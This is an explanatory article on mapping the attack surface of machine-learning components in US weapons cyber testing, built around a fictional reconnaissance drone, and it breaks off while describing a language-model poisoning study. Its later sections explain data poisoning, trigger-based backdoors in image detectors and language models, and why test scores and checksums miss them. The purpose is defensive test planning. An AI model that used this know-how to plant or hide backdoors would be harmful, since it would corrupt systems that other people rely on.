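# The attack surface of machine-learning components in weapons cybersecurity testing

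## What is an attack surface, and how do weapons testers map one?

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary could enter it, affect it or take information from it. Testers at the US Department of Defense (which its own documents have called the Department of War since September 2025) use the idea to plan cyber tests of aircraft, vehicles, radios and the software inside them. Before anyone tries to break in, a team lists the points, judges how exposed each one is and decides what to attack first. The Department calls this planning step attack surface characterization.

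The method was developed for networks, software interfaces and hardware suppliers. Weapons now also carry machine-learning components, which are software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A drone that identifies vehicles on a road learned to do so from many labelled pictures. An adversary who changed the pictures, their labels or the file that stores the trained model could change what the drone reports without touching the drone. Many of these targets are on computers that belong to a contractor, a cloud company or a public website. Whether the method can cover them depends on how it works.

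### The definition

An attack surface consists of the points on the boundary of a system, one of its elements or an environment where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. This definition comes from the *attack surface* entry in the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103, effective 25 February 2026), which governs weapons testers' work during development, refers to NIST for the definition.

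Under that wording, a point belongs on the attack surface if an attacker can try to use it, whether or not the attempt would succeed. The manual reserves the word "vulnerability" for a weakness that somebody has verified. The wording also treats causing an effect as separate from getting in. For example, a false radio signal can mislead a navigation receiver even though the sender never logs in to anything. Finally, the boundary may be that of an environment, so the surface can include the places where engineers build and maintain a system as well as the system itself.

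The older definition in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) was narrower, covering points in a system's architecture where an attacker could gain entry to compromise the system or steal information from it. Neither definition specifies how far upstream of a weapon testers should look. The attack surface can also differ from the authorization boundary, the line around the components for which an official accepts the security risk.

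The system under test is the component, system or group of systems on which a test focuses. The manual counts representative users, maintenance devices and other peripheral equipment as part of it, so a test of an aircraft can include a technician's laptop.

### From documents to a diagram

A programme's cyber working group, made up of testers, engineers, security staff and users, maps the attack surface. The programme manager has to charter the group at the start, before any contract commitment or the first request for proposals, because the group helps to write the contract clauses that give it access to the contractor's laboratories, data on its suppliers and descriptions of its software pipelines. In *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, a public briefing on the Department's guidance, Sarah Standard (2025) warned programme offices not to expect anything that isn't in the contract.

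The group first reads the requirements, design documents, descriptions of components and interfaces, the working processes of the developer and the operators, and records of how suppliers produce hardware and software. From these, it has to identify every form of communication, network connectivity, software, hardware, supply chain and human interaction.

The 2020 guidebook is more concrete than the manual about what to look for. Its authors wanted the group to include:

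- indirect connections, where the system talks to a trusted system that is itself on a network, or takes in files from removable media
- temporary connections, such as a maintenance laptop or an aircraft test kit
- ports that nobody uses in normal operation
- default settings, privileged accounts and any access that the manufacturer keeps

They also supplied a sample list for a notional mobile navigation system. Eight of its nine rows cover devices, from the satellite receiver to the radio transmitter, and the ninth covers the whole supply chain. Each row gives the interfaces, the messages that pass through them and the data at stake. The receiver, for instance, has an antenna, a fibre connection and a serial port, and takes configuration updates from the factory. The supply chain row includes media containing software updates, a website for firmware downloads and the maintenance port through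 which technicians install both.

Next the group checks its list against the manual's table of about a dozen "evolving" elements, each with prompts. The entries include commercial cloud services, the defence industry's own networks, the electromagnetic spectrum and the supply chain. One short entry covers artificial intelligence. Another covers software factories, meaning the people, tools and environments that build, test and release software. For this entry, the group should look beyond the finished weapon and evaluate the development environment itself, if possible before anyone generates code in it.

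The group then documents the weaknesses that could affect performance and draws an attack surface diagram. The diagram must show how components connect, which missions and essential functions depend on those components and connections, where an insider could do harm, and what routes an attack might take. Testers can then use it to identify which mission would suffer if a particular serial port were compromised.

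### From the diagram to a test plan

The group uses the diagram in the mission risk assessment (officially a mission-based cyber risk assessment) to decide which points to test. The assessment combines the attack surface with a criticality analysis, which identifies the functions the mission cannot do without, and with known vulnerabilities, earlier test results and intelligence about an adversary's capabilities, opportunities and intentions. The manual requires some form of collaborative wargame in which people representing attackers and defenders work with operators and design engineers. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021) describes one common format, a discussion exercise followed by analysis that sorts the risks by their effect on the mission.

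This assessment produces detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of possible vulnerabilities, and recommendations for fixes and tests, all of which inform the test plan. The rules allow the assessment to inform later testing but not to limit it. They also bar planners from leaving out a component on the grounds that they already know it will fail.

The criticality analysis and the characterization of the attack surface inform each other. When the criticality analysis identifies a new essential function, the group revises the attack surface. The group should also reassess the risk after new software releases, new components, new attack techniques, and changes in suppliers or software distribution channels. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* page lists characterization among six recurring planning activities.

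That is the main change from earlier practice. The guidebook's first edition, of July 2015, and its 2020 revision made characterization the second of six phases, though the 2020 revision also called for programmes to return to it before major milestones and after changes. A notice from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Department's acquisition staff, announced the end of the phases and said new guidance was expected in spring 2024. The third edition appeared in June 2025 and replaced the phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparation, execution, evaluation and reporting. The content of the step barely changed, and the manual's list of things to identify, from communication to human interaction, repeats the 2020 list almost word for word.

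### The two stages of operational testing

Manual 5000.103 governs developmental testing, in which engineers and testers try out parts, prototypes and whole systems, fix what fails and test again. Operational testing examines whether a military unit can carry out its mission with a system while somebody attacks it. In an August 2014 memorandum, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2014) set out a two-phase approach to the cyber part of this testing, replacing an earlier six-step process.

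The first stage is the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment (the "cooperative assessment"), in which testers look for weaknesses with the programme's help. They do not need to hide, and they can save time by asking an engineer how something works instead of finding out themselves.

In the second stage, the adversarial assessment, a team acting as the enemy attacks a unit that is using the system, and testers examine the effect on the unit's mission. Suppose a cooperative assessment of a radio finds forty flaws. The adversarial team might need only two of them to cut a company off from its artillery. But if the operators notice within a minute and switch to another channel, those two flaws matter much less. The Director wanted enough data to identify all significant vulnerabilities in the operational environment and to capture their effect on the mission.

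The 2020 guidebook had the working group rank parts of the attack surface for both developmental and operational test events. The manual still requires operational tests, even though the six phases have ended. DAU's two examples of retired terminology, "cooperative vulnerability identification" and "adversarial cybersecurity DT&E", both belonged to developmental phases.

### A notional emergency-vehicle system

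Standard's briefing applies the procedure to an invented system, using material from the Air Force's 48th Cyberspace Test Squadron. It gives an example of a finished characterization, but the opinions are hers and not official policy.

The Emergency Enterprise System has three parts: a cloud hub that manages and processes data, a gateway that communicates with the emergency vehicles, and a remote terminal with a screen and keyboard through which authorized staff use the system. The system's missions are to provide communications and to manage the vehicle fleet and the emergency response. The briefing's extract from the attack surface table has four rows.

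| External entity | Access vector | First susceptible component | Data direction | Access controls (role / network / file) | Technical rating | Threat rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data bus | Ethernet port | Gateway | Inbound | Yes / No / Yes | 4 | 5 |
| USB device | USB port | Terminal | Both ways | No / No / No | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway vendor | Supply system | Gateway | Inbound | Not applicable | 5 | 5 |
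| Terminal vendor | Supply system | Terminal | Inbound | Not applicable | 5 | 5 |

The external entity is whatever is outside the boundary, and the access vector is its route in. The first susceptible component is the first part of the system that a malicious input could affect. Three kinds of access control follow: permissions based on a user's role, lists of network connections the system will accept, and lists of who may read or change which files. The technical rating is a score from 1 to 5 for how feasible an attack through the interface would be. The threat rating uses the same scale for the adversary's skill and interest, according to intelligence reports.

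The USB port gets a technical rating of 1 because administrators have disabled the ports on the terminals, the ports have been destroyed with epoxy, and nobody is supposed to use them. On access controls alone it would look like the worst entry, since it has none of the three and data could flow both ways. The threat rating stays at 4 because the adversary in the scenario is good at attacks through removable media, which can reach computers with no network connection, and gluing up a port does not change that skill.

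The two vendor rows get 5 for technical feasibility because test agencies have already demonstrated successful attacks through the supply chain. They also get 5 for threat because, in the notional intelligence, the adversary has the expertise, motive and opportunity. Access controls do not apply here, presumably because they limit what users and connections can do once the equipment is running, while the owner has already chosen to trust the vendor's product when it arrives. The owner also can't seal off this route with an equivalent of epoxy, because the system needs the manufacturer's equipment and patches to keep working.

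The squadron gave the vehicle data bus a technical score of 4, just short of the top. The bus is the wiring over which a vehicle's electronic parts exchange messages. It cannot check who sent a message, so it accepts any that is correctly formed. The squadron withheld the top score because an attacker would need either physical access or a more sophisticated remote technique.

Each score is a judgement supported by a sentence or two of reasoning. The extract has no formula for combining the two ratings. The 1-to-5 scale is an Air Force approach, and the manual's characterization procedure prescribes no scale. A rating also applies only to the system as it was when rated. If a technician swapped in a replacement terminal with a working USB port, the port's rating of 1 would be wrong, which is one reason to keep a dead port on the list.

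After the table, the briefing moves on to the mission risk assessment, which shows how an attack would affect the mission. In its sample finding, an attacker cuts the navigation data flowing from the gateway to the terminal, and the staff lose the vehicles' real-time positions. The impact on the fleet-management mission is high.

Two of the briefing's tests follow fairly directly from the table. In one, testers simulate attacks through the vehicle data bus and check whether the gateway detects them, isolates the damage and switches to a limited mode that still reports locations. The written requirement allows 60 seconds for the switch, while the test case sets a target of under five. In the other, testers simulate a compromised patch on its way from the developer's environment to the cloud hub. The patch carries code that alters vehicle data, and the testers deploy it to the gateways to see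 whether the system detects it. They then simulate a catastrophic failure of the gateways to see whether the system can restore accurate data. Because this test starts with a patch that is already compromised, it measures how the system copes with a supply chain attack but not how hard the vendor would be to penetrate.

### What a trained model is

When a vendor ships a trained model, that supply route has a good deal more inside it, and describing it takes some vocabulary.

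A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. A model that recognizes vehicles takes a picture as input and might output a labeled box around each vehicle.

Engineers do not choose the weights by hand. They assemble a dataset, which here means a collection of pictures, and have people attach a label to each one: the correct answer, such as a box around a shape under some trees and the word "truck". Training is the process that sets the weights from these pairs. A program shows the model a picture, compares its answer with the label, and shifts the weights slightly so that the error gets smaller. It repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times. Written out, training looks for the weights *w* that make the average error as small as possible:

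(1/*N*) × Σ *ℓ*( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of examples, *x*ᵢ is a picture, *y*ᵢ is its label, *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) is the model's answer, and *ℓ* is a rule that scores how wrong the answer is. The formula contains no description of a truck, so whatever the model learns about trucks in training comes from the pictures and labels. A person who can change either can therefore influence the weights. Engineers commonly download a general image model that someone else has trained and published, then train it further on their own examples. In that case, the weights also depend on the earlier trainer's choices.

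Before using the model, engineers score it on pictures kept out of training, because a model can do well on examples used in training and badly on new ones. If the score is good enough, they save the weights as a file and place that version in a model registry, the store from which an organization draws approved versions for testing and use. Deployment means installing a version where it will run, on a server or aboard an aircraft. Retraining means training the model again with new data, for instance because the enemy has painted its vehicles a different colour. It produces a new set of weights, though the software around them may stay the same.

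The training pipeline is the whole chain of data, people, code and computers that produces a trained model.

### Dunlin, a notional drone

The example from here on is a small reconnaissance drone named Dunlin. The drone, its suppliers and its networks are fictional, as is the emergency-vehicle system. Dunlin flies over roads with a camera. A model on board draws a box around each vehicle and labels its type (car, truck, tank, missile launcher). The drone sends the marked pictures to a ground station, where an analyst decides what to do about them. The model does not fire anything, but if it labels a missile launcher as a truck, the analyst may not examine the picture further.

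| Part of the pipeline | Name | Who runs it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military data source | Overlook | The Army | Footage from earlier reconnaissance flights |
| Public data source | RoadPix | Volunteers, on a public website | Photographs of vehicles that anyone can download |
| Labelling firm | Oxbow Labelling | A subcontractor | Boxes and vehicle names for each picture |
| Cloud training environment | Millrace | The drone's maker, on computers it rents from a cloud company | Trained weights, saved as a file |
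| Model registry | Stockroom | The drone's maker, with approval by the Army programme office | Approved model versions |
| Update link | Towline | The Army, with equipment from the drone's maker | New versions, sent to ground stations and loaded onto drones |

The path of one video frame shows how the parts connect. A reconnaissance flight films a truck half hidden by trees, and the footage goes into Overlook, which sits on a classified network. An Army officer clears the clip for wider use, and it moves to an unclassified network, where one of Oxbow's staff draws a box around the truck and picks its name from a menu. The labelled frame joins the RoadPix photographs in Millrace, where the maker's engineers further train an image model they downloaded from a public site. The frame shifts the model's weights slightly. The engineers test the new version and put it in Stockroom, the programme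 office approves it, and Towline carries it to a ground station, whose crew loads it onto Dunlin before the next flight. That flight brings back more footage for Overlook. Every three months the maker retrains the model on whatever has accumulated.

A working group using the 2020 guidebook would have little trouble with the aircraft itself. It would list the camera, the radio, the maintenance port, the ground station and the people who handle them. It would also find Towline, because the guidebook's sample list includes software updates. RoadPix, Oxbow and Millrace would be harder to identify. They have no direct connection to the drone, and two of them may serve other customers outside the Army. A table like the one for the emergency vehicles could cover all three in a single row, "drone vendor, supply system, inbound", without naming them.

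## What changes when a component's behaviour is learned from data?

A map of the Dunlin drone's ports and interfaces leaves out most of the places where someone could change its model's behaviour, because training determines that behaviour before the model file reaches the drone.

### Training as a function

As a mathematical function, training looks like this:

weights = A(data, labels, code, starting model, settings)

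A stands for one run of the training process. Dunlin's data come from Overlook and RoadPix, its labels from Oxbow, and its starting model from a public site. The code is the maker's training program and the software libraries it depends on. The settings include how many times the program goes through the pictures and how far it shifts the weights at each step.

An adversary who can alter any of these arguments can alter the weights. Suppose someone replaces a few hundred photographs on RoadPix, so that the data *D* become *D*′. The next training run produces weights *w*′ instead of *w*. The drone's output for a video frame *x* may then change from *f*(*x*; *w*) to *f*(*x*; *w*′), even though the camera, the radio, the onboard software and the frame are unchanged.

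Write access doesn't guarantee control, though. A few hundred pictures among millions may hardly move the weights, and engineers would notice if a clumsy change lowered the model's score on pictures kept out of training. A careful attacker therefore wants a backdoor, where *f*(*x*; *w*′) equals *f*(*x*; *w*) on ordinary frames but differs on frames containing a chosen trigger, such as a stripe painted on a vehicle's roof. If none of the test pictures contains the stripe, the test score won't reveal the backdoor.

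Ordinary software similarly depends on its source code, its libraries and the tools that built it. An attacker who gets into the build can change the program without touching the machine that will run it. But that attacker usually leaves instructions that a reviewer could find and read, whereas one who attacks through the training pictures leaves only additional pictures and slightly different weights.

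### How such an attack looks to a tester

An attack through training data can take months and pass through several organizations, whereas an attacker who plugs a device into a working USB port often affects the computer behind it within seconds. A photograph that goes onto RoadPix in January might reach Millrace in March and shape a version that the programme office approves in April and that flies in June. Testers who spent two weeks in June attacking the radio and the ground station would see no sign of the attack on the networks they were watching. The classic table's column for the first susceptible component doesn't help much either, because the photograph first affects the training run in Millrace, while the mistake happens on a drone over a road.

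The resulting flaw has no faulty line of code and no catalogue number, which matters because testers rely heavily on catalogues. Under the Department of War manual, testers check products against the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public list of known software flaws. Each flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so a scanner can recognize the affected version wherever it turns up. Such a scan might well find a flaw in the library that Dunlin uses to open image files, but it would not find a mistaken association between canvas covers and trucks, which exists only in one maker's weights and has not been reported.

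Integrity checks have a similar gap. An engineer can detect changes made to the weights after training by computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and comparing it with the one on record. But if the weights were already flawed when training ended, the recorded checksum is that of the flawed file, and the check passes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), written for the people who assess and authorize AI systems, includes both integrity checks and CVE scans in a model's initial validation. The guide acknowledges that scanning is only one element of managing the risk, and that altered data or labels can embed vulnerabilities that "may not be easily detectable".

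One change can also reach every system that uses the model. All the Dunlins that load a version from Stockroom get the same weights, so they will tend to make the same mistake on the same vehicle, and sending a second drone to check on the first would not help. The guide recommends keeping models in a secure catalogue so that other teams can use them on different missions or train them further for new tasks. This saves work, but it can also spread a flaw to more systems, although further training may remove the flaw in some cases. Ordinary software updates spread flaws too. The main difference with a learned model is that nobody may be able to tell which products share the problem.

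### Four more columns

A cyber working group could record these differences by adding four columns to the classic attack surface table. The columns are this reference's own synthesis, and no official procedure prescribes them:

- who can write to the input
- at which stage they can do so
- how long a change persists
- whether anyone could trace it afterwards

The write-access column fills a gap in the emergency-vehicle table, where access controls in the vendor rows were marked "not applicable". The word "vendor" covers specific people with specific permissions, and the general public has write access to some training inputs.

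The stage matters because it determines which later checks a change has to get past. The Department of Defense tailoring guide points out that the attack surface also depends on when an organization stops a model's learning. If a model kept learning in flight, an attacker could use any scene it filmed as an entry point.

The table includes a column for persistence because deleting a flawed model does not remove the cause of the flaw. If the maker withdraws a version from Stockroom and retrains on the same photographs, the new version may well have the same flaw. The last column, on tracing, shows whether an investigator could work backwards from a mistake to the input that caused it.

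Filled in for Dunlin, with notional judgements, the new columns might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | Stage | How long a change persists | Can anyone trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadPix photographs | Anyone with an account | Data collection | Through every retraining, until someone removes the pictures from the maker's copy | Only if the maker recorded what it downloaded and when |
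| Oxbow's labels | Labelling staff and their supervisors | Labelling | Until someone labels the pictures again | Yes, if Oxbow logs who drew each box |
| Starting model | Its publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Before the maker's training | As long as the maker builds on it, though further training may weaken the effect | To the download, but perhaps not to the publisher's own data |
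| Training code and settings | The maker's engineers and Millrace's administrators | Training | In the weights, even after someone restores the original files | Yes, if the maker keeps old versions and access logs |
| Weights in Stockroom | The registry's administrators | Storage | Until a clean version replaces them | Yes, if the maker kept a checksum from the end of training |

The technical and threat ratings would stay where they are, but a rating for RoadPix would have to reflect both how easy it is to upload a picture and how likely the picture is to change the model in a way that helps an attacker. Uploading is very easy, but the likelihood of a useful change is much harder to judge.

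### What the official lists cover

The manual's short entry on artificial intelligence covers machine learning, language processing, robotics and "big data applications". Under its three prompts, the group should consider "training and model parameter data poisoning", altered analytics and other attacks, and model extraction. Extraction means copying a model, typically by sending it many inputs and training a second model on the answers. The Department of War does not define altered analytics, which presumably means tampering with the results a system computes. It is also unclear whether poisoning covers direct changes to the weights or only changes to the training data. All three prompts use the verb "consider", whereas the prompts for software factories use "evaluate".

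The tailoring guide goes much further and relies heavily on ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS draws on attacks observed in the real world and realistic demonstrations by red teams, and it organizes them by the attacker's goal and method.

The guide uses this to build tables of threats for different phases of a system's life. The design phase has one broad threat, in which an adversary compromises the hardware, data, software or model that a supplier provides. Development has four: model poisoning, unauthorized access, improper configuration, and theft of training data to build a substitute model. The table for systems in use has 23. These counts are weak evidence of where the danger lies, because the longest table mixes attacks such as evading the model with general conditions such as misconfiguration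 and an attacker's preparations, such as verifying that an attack works. The guide describes the tables as a reasonable starting point, not a complete analysis.

Set against the arguments of the training function, the two documents compare as follows.

| What the adversary changes or uses | Manual's AI entry | Tailoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Adding new data or altering existing data |
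| Labels | No separate mention | Altering labels |
| Training code | No mention | "Logic corruption", a change to the learning process or the model |
| Starting model | Possibly, as "model parameter data" | Compromise of a supplier's model |
| Settings | No mention | Improper configuration |
| Inputs to the finished model | Possibly, as "other attacks" | Evasion and chaff data |
| Answers from the finished model | Model extraction | Extraction, and inference about the training data |

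NIST has a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models that learn. GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* describes four types of attack in it: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. This list appears to come from the edition before NIST's 2025 revision. An evasion attack alters an input after deployment to change the system's response, as a camouflage pattern might. Poisoning usually happens during training, through corrupted data. Privacy attacks try to extract information about the model or its training data, and abuse attacks plant false information in a source the system uses.

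The taxonomy helps separate a painted truck, which fools a sound model, from a poisoned training photograph, which produces an unsound one. Both might lead Dunlin to report the wrong vehicle, but they call for different tests and different fixes. NIST's four types and ATLAS classify attacks but can't list the places where a particular system is open to them, so a working group still has to find out that Dunlin's pictures come from RoadPix and who can upload them.

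### The planned appendix on AI

The Department intended to give testers more help. Standard's July 2025 briefing listed an online Appendix M to the cyber testing guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, due in August, but it is unclear whether the appendix came out. The change record of the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) shows that the guidebook had reached version 3.1 by 5 March 2026, but not what had changed. The manual's reference list, from the month before, does not include the appendix. It may exist on a restricted site, since the tailoring guide directs readers to a copy of the guidebook that requires a Department access card. Because its advice is unknown, the manual's three prompts are the firmest public guidance on what cyber testers should include when mapping a model's attack surface.

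The same testing office does have a longer document on AI, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Jordan and Sparrow (2025) introduced it to practitioners in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, listing its topics as the development of AI, its data, synthetic data, how much testers can see of a model, and how AI might change testing. These topics overlap with the inputs to the training function, but a cyber working group would have to make the connection itself.

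### Do the existing entries already suffice?

A programme office could reasonably argue that it doesn't need a new method. Training data, labels and models all come from a supplier, pass over a network and are stored on a computer, and the manual already has entries for supply chains, cloud services and software factories. These entries are examples that a group can add to, and the manual has the group include AI experts where appropriate. Its description of threat hunting also covers automated tests that try to set off hidden triggers. The tailoring guide says that trust and integrity in the supply chain could mitigate most of the threats that come with acquiring AI, although it also calls for tests under realistic attack. A separate method would need its own team and paperwork, and each team might assume the other had checked the training computers.

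Attackers may also prefer simple methods. According to *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), an adversary can subvert a model just by modifying configuration files or parts of the data pipeline. Protecting files from unauthorized changes is ordinary security work. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, likewise expects the service to depend on cyber defences that deny attackers access to its data and limit their queries to its models.

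The same two works provide the starting point for arguing that learned components need a separate test method. According to the 2023 article, traditional testing may overlook the infrastructure that supports a model. The National Academies chapter gives testers a task that no scan performs, which is to make the model fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitoring system detects the failure. Searching for a real backdoor is harder. A black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, before counting variations in colour, size or position. Models often respond to similar patterns, so a tester need not find the exact one, but trying patches at random is unlikely to work. The search requires people who understand model training and statistics, and a network penetration team may have none.

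Two attacks on Dunlin help decide between these views. In the first, an adversary steals the password of one of the maker's engineers, logs in to Millrace and edits the training program so that it relabels some missile launchers as trucks. The existing entries cover this attack. Under the software-factory entry, the group should evaluate the processes and tools in the development pipeline, and the cloud entry covers the logical components of the hosting service. Without needing to know how the model works, a competent group would list the engineers' accounts and the store of training code, and ask who can change the code and who reviews the changes.

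In the second attack, the adversary opens a RoadPix account and uploads several hundred photographs of missile launchers under canvas covers that make them look like trucks. Oxbow's staff label them as trucks in good faith. The maker downloads the pictures, and the model learns to classify the covered launchers as trucks. Later, the enemy drapes the same covers over real launchers. Nobody has stolen a password or changed a program, and every file is a valid photograph.

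The three entries cover this case poorly. The supply-chain entry concentrates on software, libraries, firmware, hardware and bills of materials, which the Department of War defines as records of the components used to build those things. Photographs aren't among those components, and a volunteer on a public website isn't a supplier that the Department could bar from contracts. An evaluation of the cloud service and the software factory might find the program that downloads the pictures, but the program would be working as intended. Denying access to the data doesn't protect it when the source is open to everyone.

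The manual as a whole does a little better, because its AI entry directs the group to consider poisoned training data. The tailoring guide also advises organizations to identify trustworthy sources of data. But in its main description of poisoning, the attacker first gains access to the training environment or, alternatively, uses the supply chain, whereas the uploader never goes near Millrace.

A working group could cover the second attack by adding a row for each argument of the training function to its existing map of accounts, computers and firms. The RoadPix row would list "anyone with an account" under write access, which would give the group a reason to bring in someone who can examine the photographs.

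## How could an adversary tamper with stored training data?

Strangers can't open accounts on Overlook, the Army's store of reconnaissance footage, as they can on RoadPix. But an adversary could still get in through the reconnaissance units that load footage, the administrators who correct its records, or the contractors who maintain the software that moves files in and out. Programmes other than Dunlin probably have uses for the footage too, so tampering with it could affect weapons that Dunlin's testers have never heard of.

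### What the Department's shared stores hold

The Department's Advana (short for "Advancing Analytics") is a real and much larger repository. According to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) in May 2025, from 437 source systems in at least 55 military and federal organizations. The data concern finance, logistics, readiness and similar business, and are not training pictures for weapons, so the audit is only indirect evidence about the data behind a model like Dunlin's. But the auditors examined who could interfere with data entering the repository, which a cyber working group needs to know.

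The auditors examined the links to 387 non-financial systems and found that 78 of the systems had no agreement assigning responsibility for the link. Twenty-nine people had privileged access, which let them change the links' settings or affect data processing, but the access forms for 26 of them did not support that privilege. Fourteen forms for contractors listed expiry dates that had passed, some as long ago as May 2019. The office running Advana had no validation checks of its own on incoming non-financial data, although users of the three systems the auditors studied closely had built some.

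The official who replied for that office said that it reviewed privileged users every month, but that more than 10,000 users could manage interfaces and there was a practical limit to reviewing them all. The Department of War Inspector General answered that the 29 had security functions that ordinary users lacked. The auditors reported no tampering, but a tester would have had trouble getting a reliable list of the people who could alter incoming data.

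Advana has since become the War Data Platform, and the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) describes an effort to expand its core for warfighting and intelligence missions. Accenture Federal Services recently won the main integration contract, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). The Department of War has also announced that independent examiners gave a clean opinion on the platform's controls over financial reporting from November 2025 to June 2026. The Inspector General's audit didn't cover those controls, so the opinion doesn't settle the auditors' concerns.

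A closer match for Dunlin is the Unclassified Data Lake of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. NGA (2025) reports that the data lake holds 1.4 million images, nearly 200 terabytes, and has more than 200 users in government, companies and universities. Most of the images come from commercial satellite firms. According to NGA's introduction to the service, users can import models, run them on the images, organize labelling jobs and build labelled training sets. NGA says the data lake has users at the University of Missouri, the Naval Research Laboratory and Maven, NGA's programme for detecting objects in imagery.

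These figures are for users and organizations with access, not weapons programmes, and access does not imply permission to alter an image. An organization needs a written agreement with NGA before its staff can use the store, and new data enter through a separate secure route. A working group mapping such a store would list the satellite firms and that route as ways to introduce a bad image, and the labelling workbench as a way to introduce a bad training set.

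### One record, many programmes

Clear pictures of rare missile launchers are hard to get and expensive to label, so it makes sense for programmes that need them to share the same copies. But if ten programmes train on Overlook, an attacker who alters one clip in a single intrusion can get it into ten training runs. The effect can spread further if those programmes pass on their models, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists sharing data, models and detections with partners among Maven's achievements.

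Policy favours more sharing. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) ordered its components to keep catalogues of their data at every classification level. Its chief digital and AI office may direct the release of any Department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines, and anyone who refuses the office's request has seven days to justify the refusal. These rules let more people read the data without letting more people change it. But people who can read the data make copies, and a bad clip deleted from the store remains in any copy a contractor made earlier.

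Sharing training data also helps the defence. One team can protect a single store better than ten teams can each protect their own, and the more people look at the same pictures, the more likely someone is to notice an odd one.

Dunlin's attack surface table needs several rows for Overlook because the people who can write to it have very different levels of access. The entries are hypothetical.

| Way in | Who can write | What they could change | How long a change persists | Can anyone trace it? |
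|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of new footage | Reconnaissance units and their ground equipment | The clips they add | In every later copy, until someone withdraws the clip | Yes, if each clip names its unit and aircraft |
| Administration | Army administrators and support contractors | Any stored clip or its description | Until someone restores an earlier version | Only if the administrators cannot edit the logs |
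| Conversion software | The contractor that maintains it | Every clip that passes through | In the converted clips, even after a repair to the software | Yes, if the store keeps the originals |
| The maker's copy in Millrace | The maker's engineers and Millrace's administrators | Only what Dunlin trains on | Until the maker takes a fresh copy | Yes, by comparison with Overlook |

### What poisoned data can do to a model

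The simplest kind of data poisoning makes a model worse at everything. It is also the easiest to catch, because the model then does badly on pictures kept out of training. The National Academies report therefore counts ordinary performance testing as a defence against this kind of attack.

A narrower attack damages the model's performance on one class of object. Suppose missile launchers make up 0.2% of the vehicles in Dunlin's test pictures. A model that gets every launcher wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, which engineers could easily mistake for chance. Scoring each class separately would expose the problem at once. In *AutoDetect*, a 2025 study from the Dutch research organization TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues expect thorough testing to reveal a military model that fails on a whole class.

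Both kinds of test miss a backdoor because the model errs only when the trigger is present. Research on backdoors in image models goes back to BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017). *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, in which the attacker adds a small coloured patch, the trigger, to some training pictures and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model then learns its normal task and an extra rule that the patch means that class.

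Dunlin's model is an object detector, so it has to find each vehicle as well as name it, which gives an attacker more kinds of error to aim for. A vehicle with the trigger might get the wrong name or no box, or the model might draw a box where there is no vehicle. A missing box is probably worse than a wrong name for the analyst at the ground station, because nothing on the screen would prompt them to check that spot again.

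Some attacks need false labels. Others alter only the pictures and leave the labels correct. These are harder, but they suit an intruder in Overlook, who reaches the footage before Oxbow's staff have labelled it.

### Share or number?

How much an attacker has to change depends on whether a given attack needs a share of the data or a number of examples. If a dataset has *n* clean pictures and an attacker adds *p* poisoned ones, the poisoned share is

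*s* = *p* / (*n* + *p*)

and the number needed to reach a given share is *p* = *s* × *n* / (1 − *s*). Some researchers have the attacker alter pictures already in the set, as in *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detectors. The total then stays fixed, but at small shares the difference hardly matters.

| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures for a 1% share | Poisoned pictures for a 10% share | Share made up by 250 poisoned pictures |
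|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 101 | about 1,111 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10,101 | about 111,111 | 0.025% |
| 100,000,000 | about 1,010,101 | about 11,111,111 | 0.00025% |

If an attack requires tampering with 1% of a dataset of one million images, the attacker needs about 10,000 images, and somebody might notice so many arriving. If it requires a fixed number, such as 250, the attacker needs no more than that even when the dataset is larger. Collecting more clean data therefore makes a fixed-share attack harder but does nothing against a fixed-number attack.

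### The language-model experiment

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text in some set-ups and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total. A successful backdoor would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

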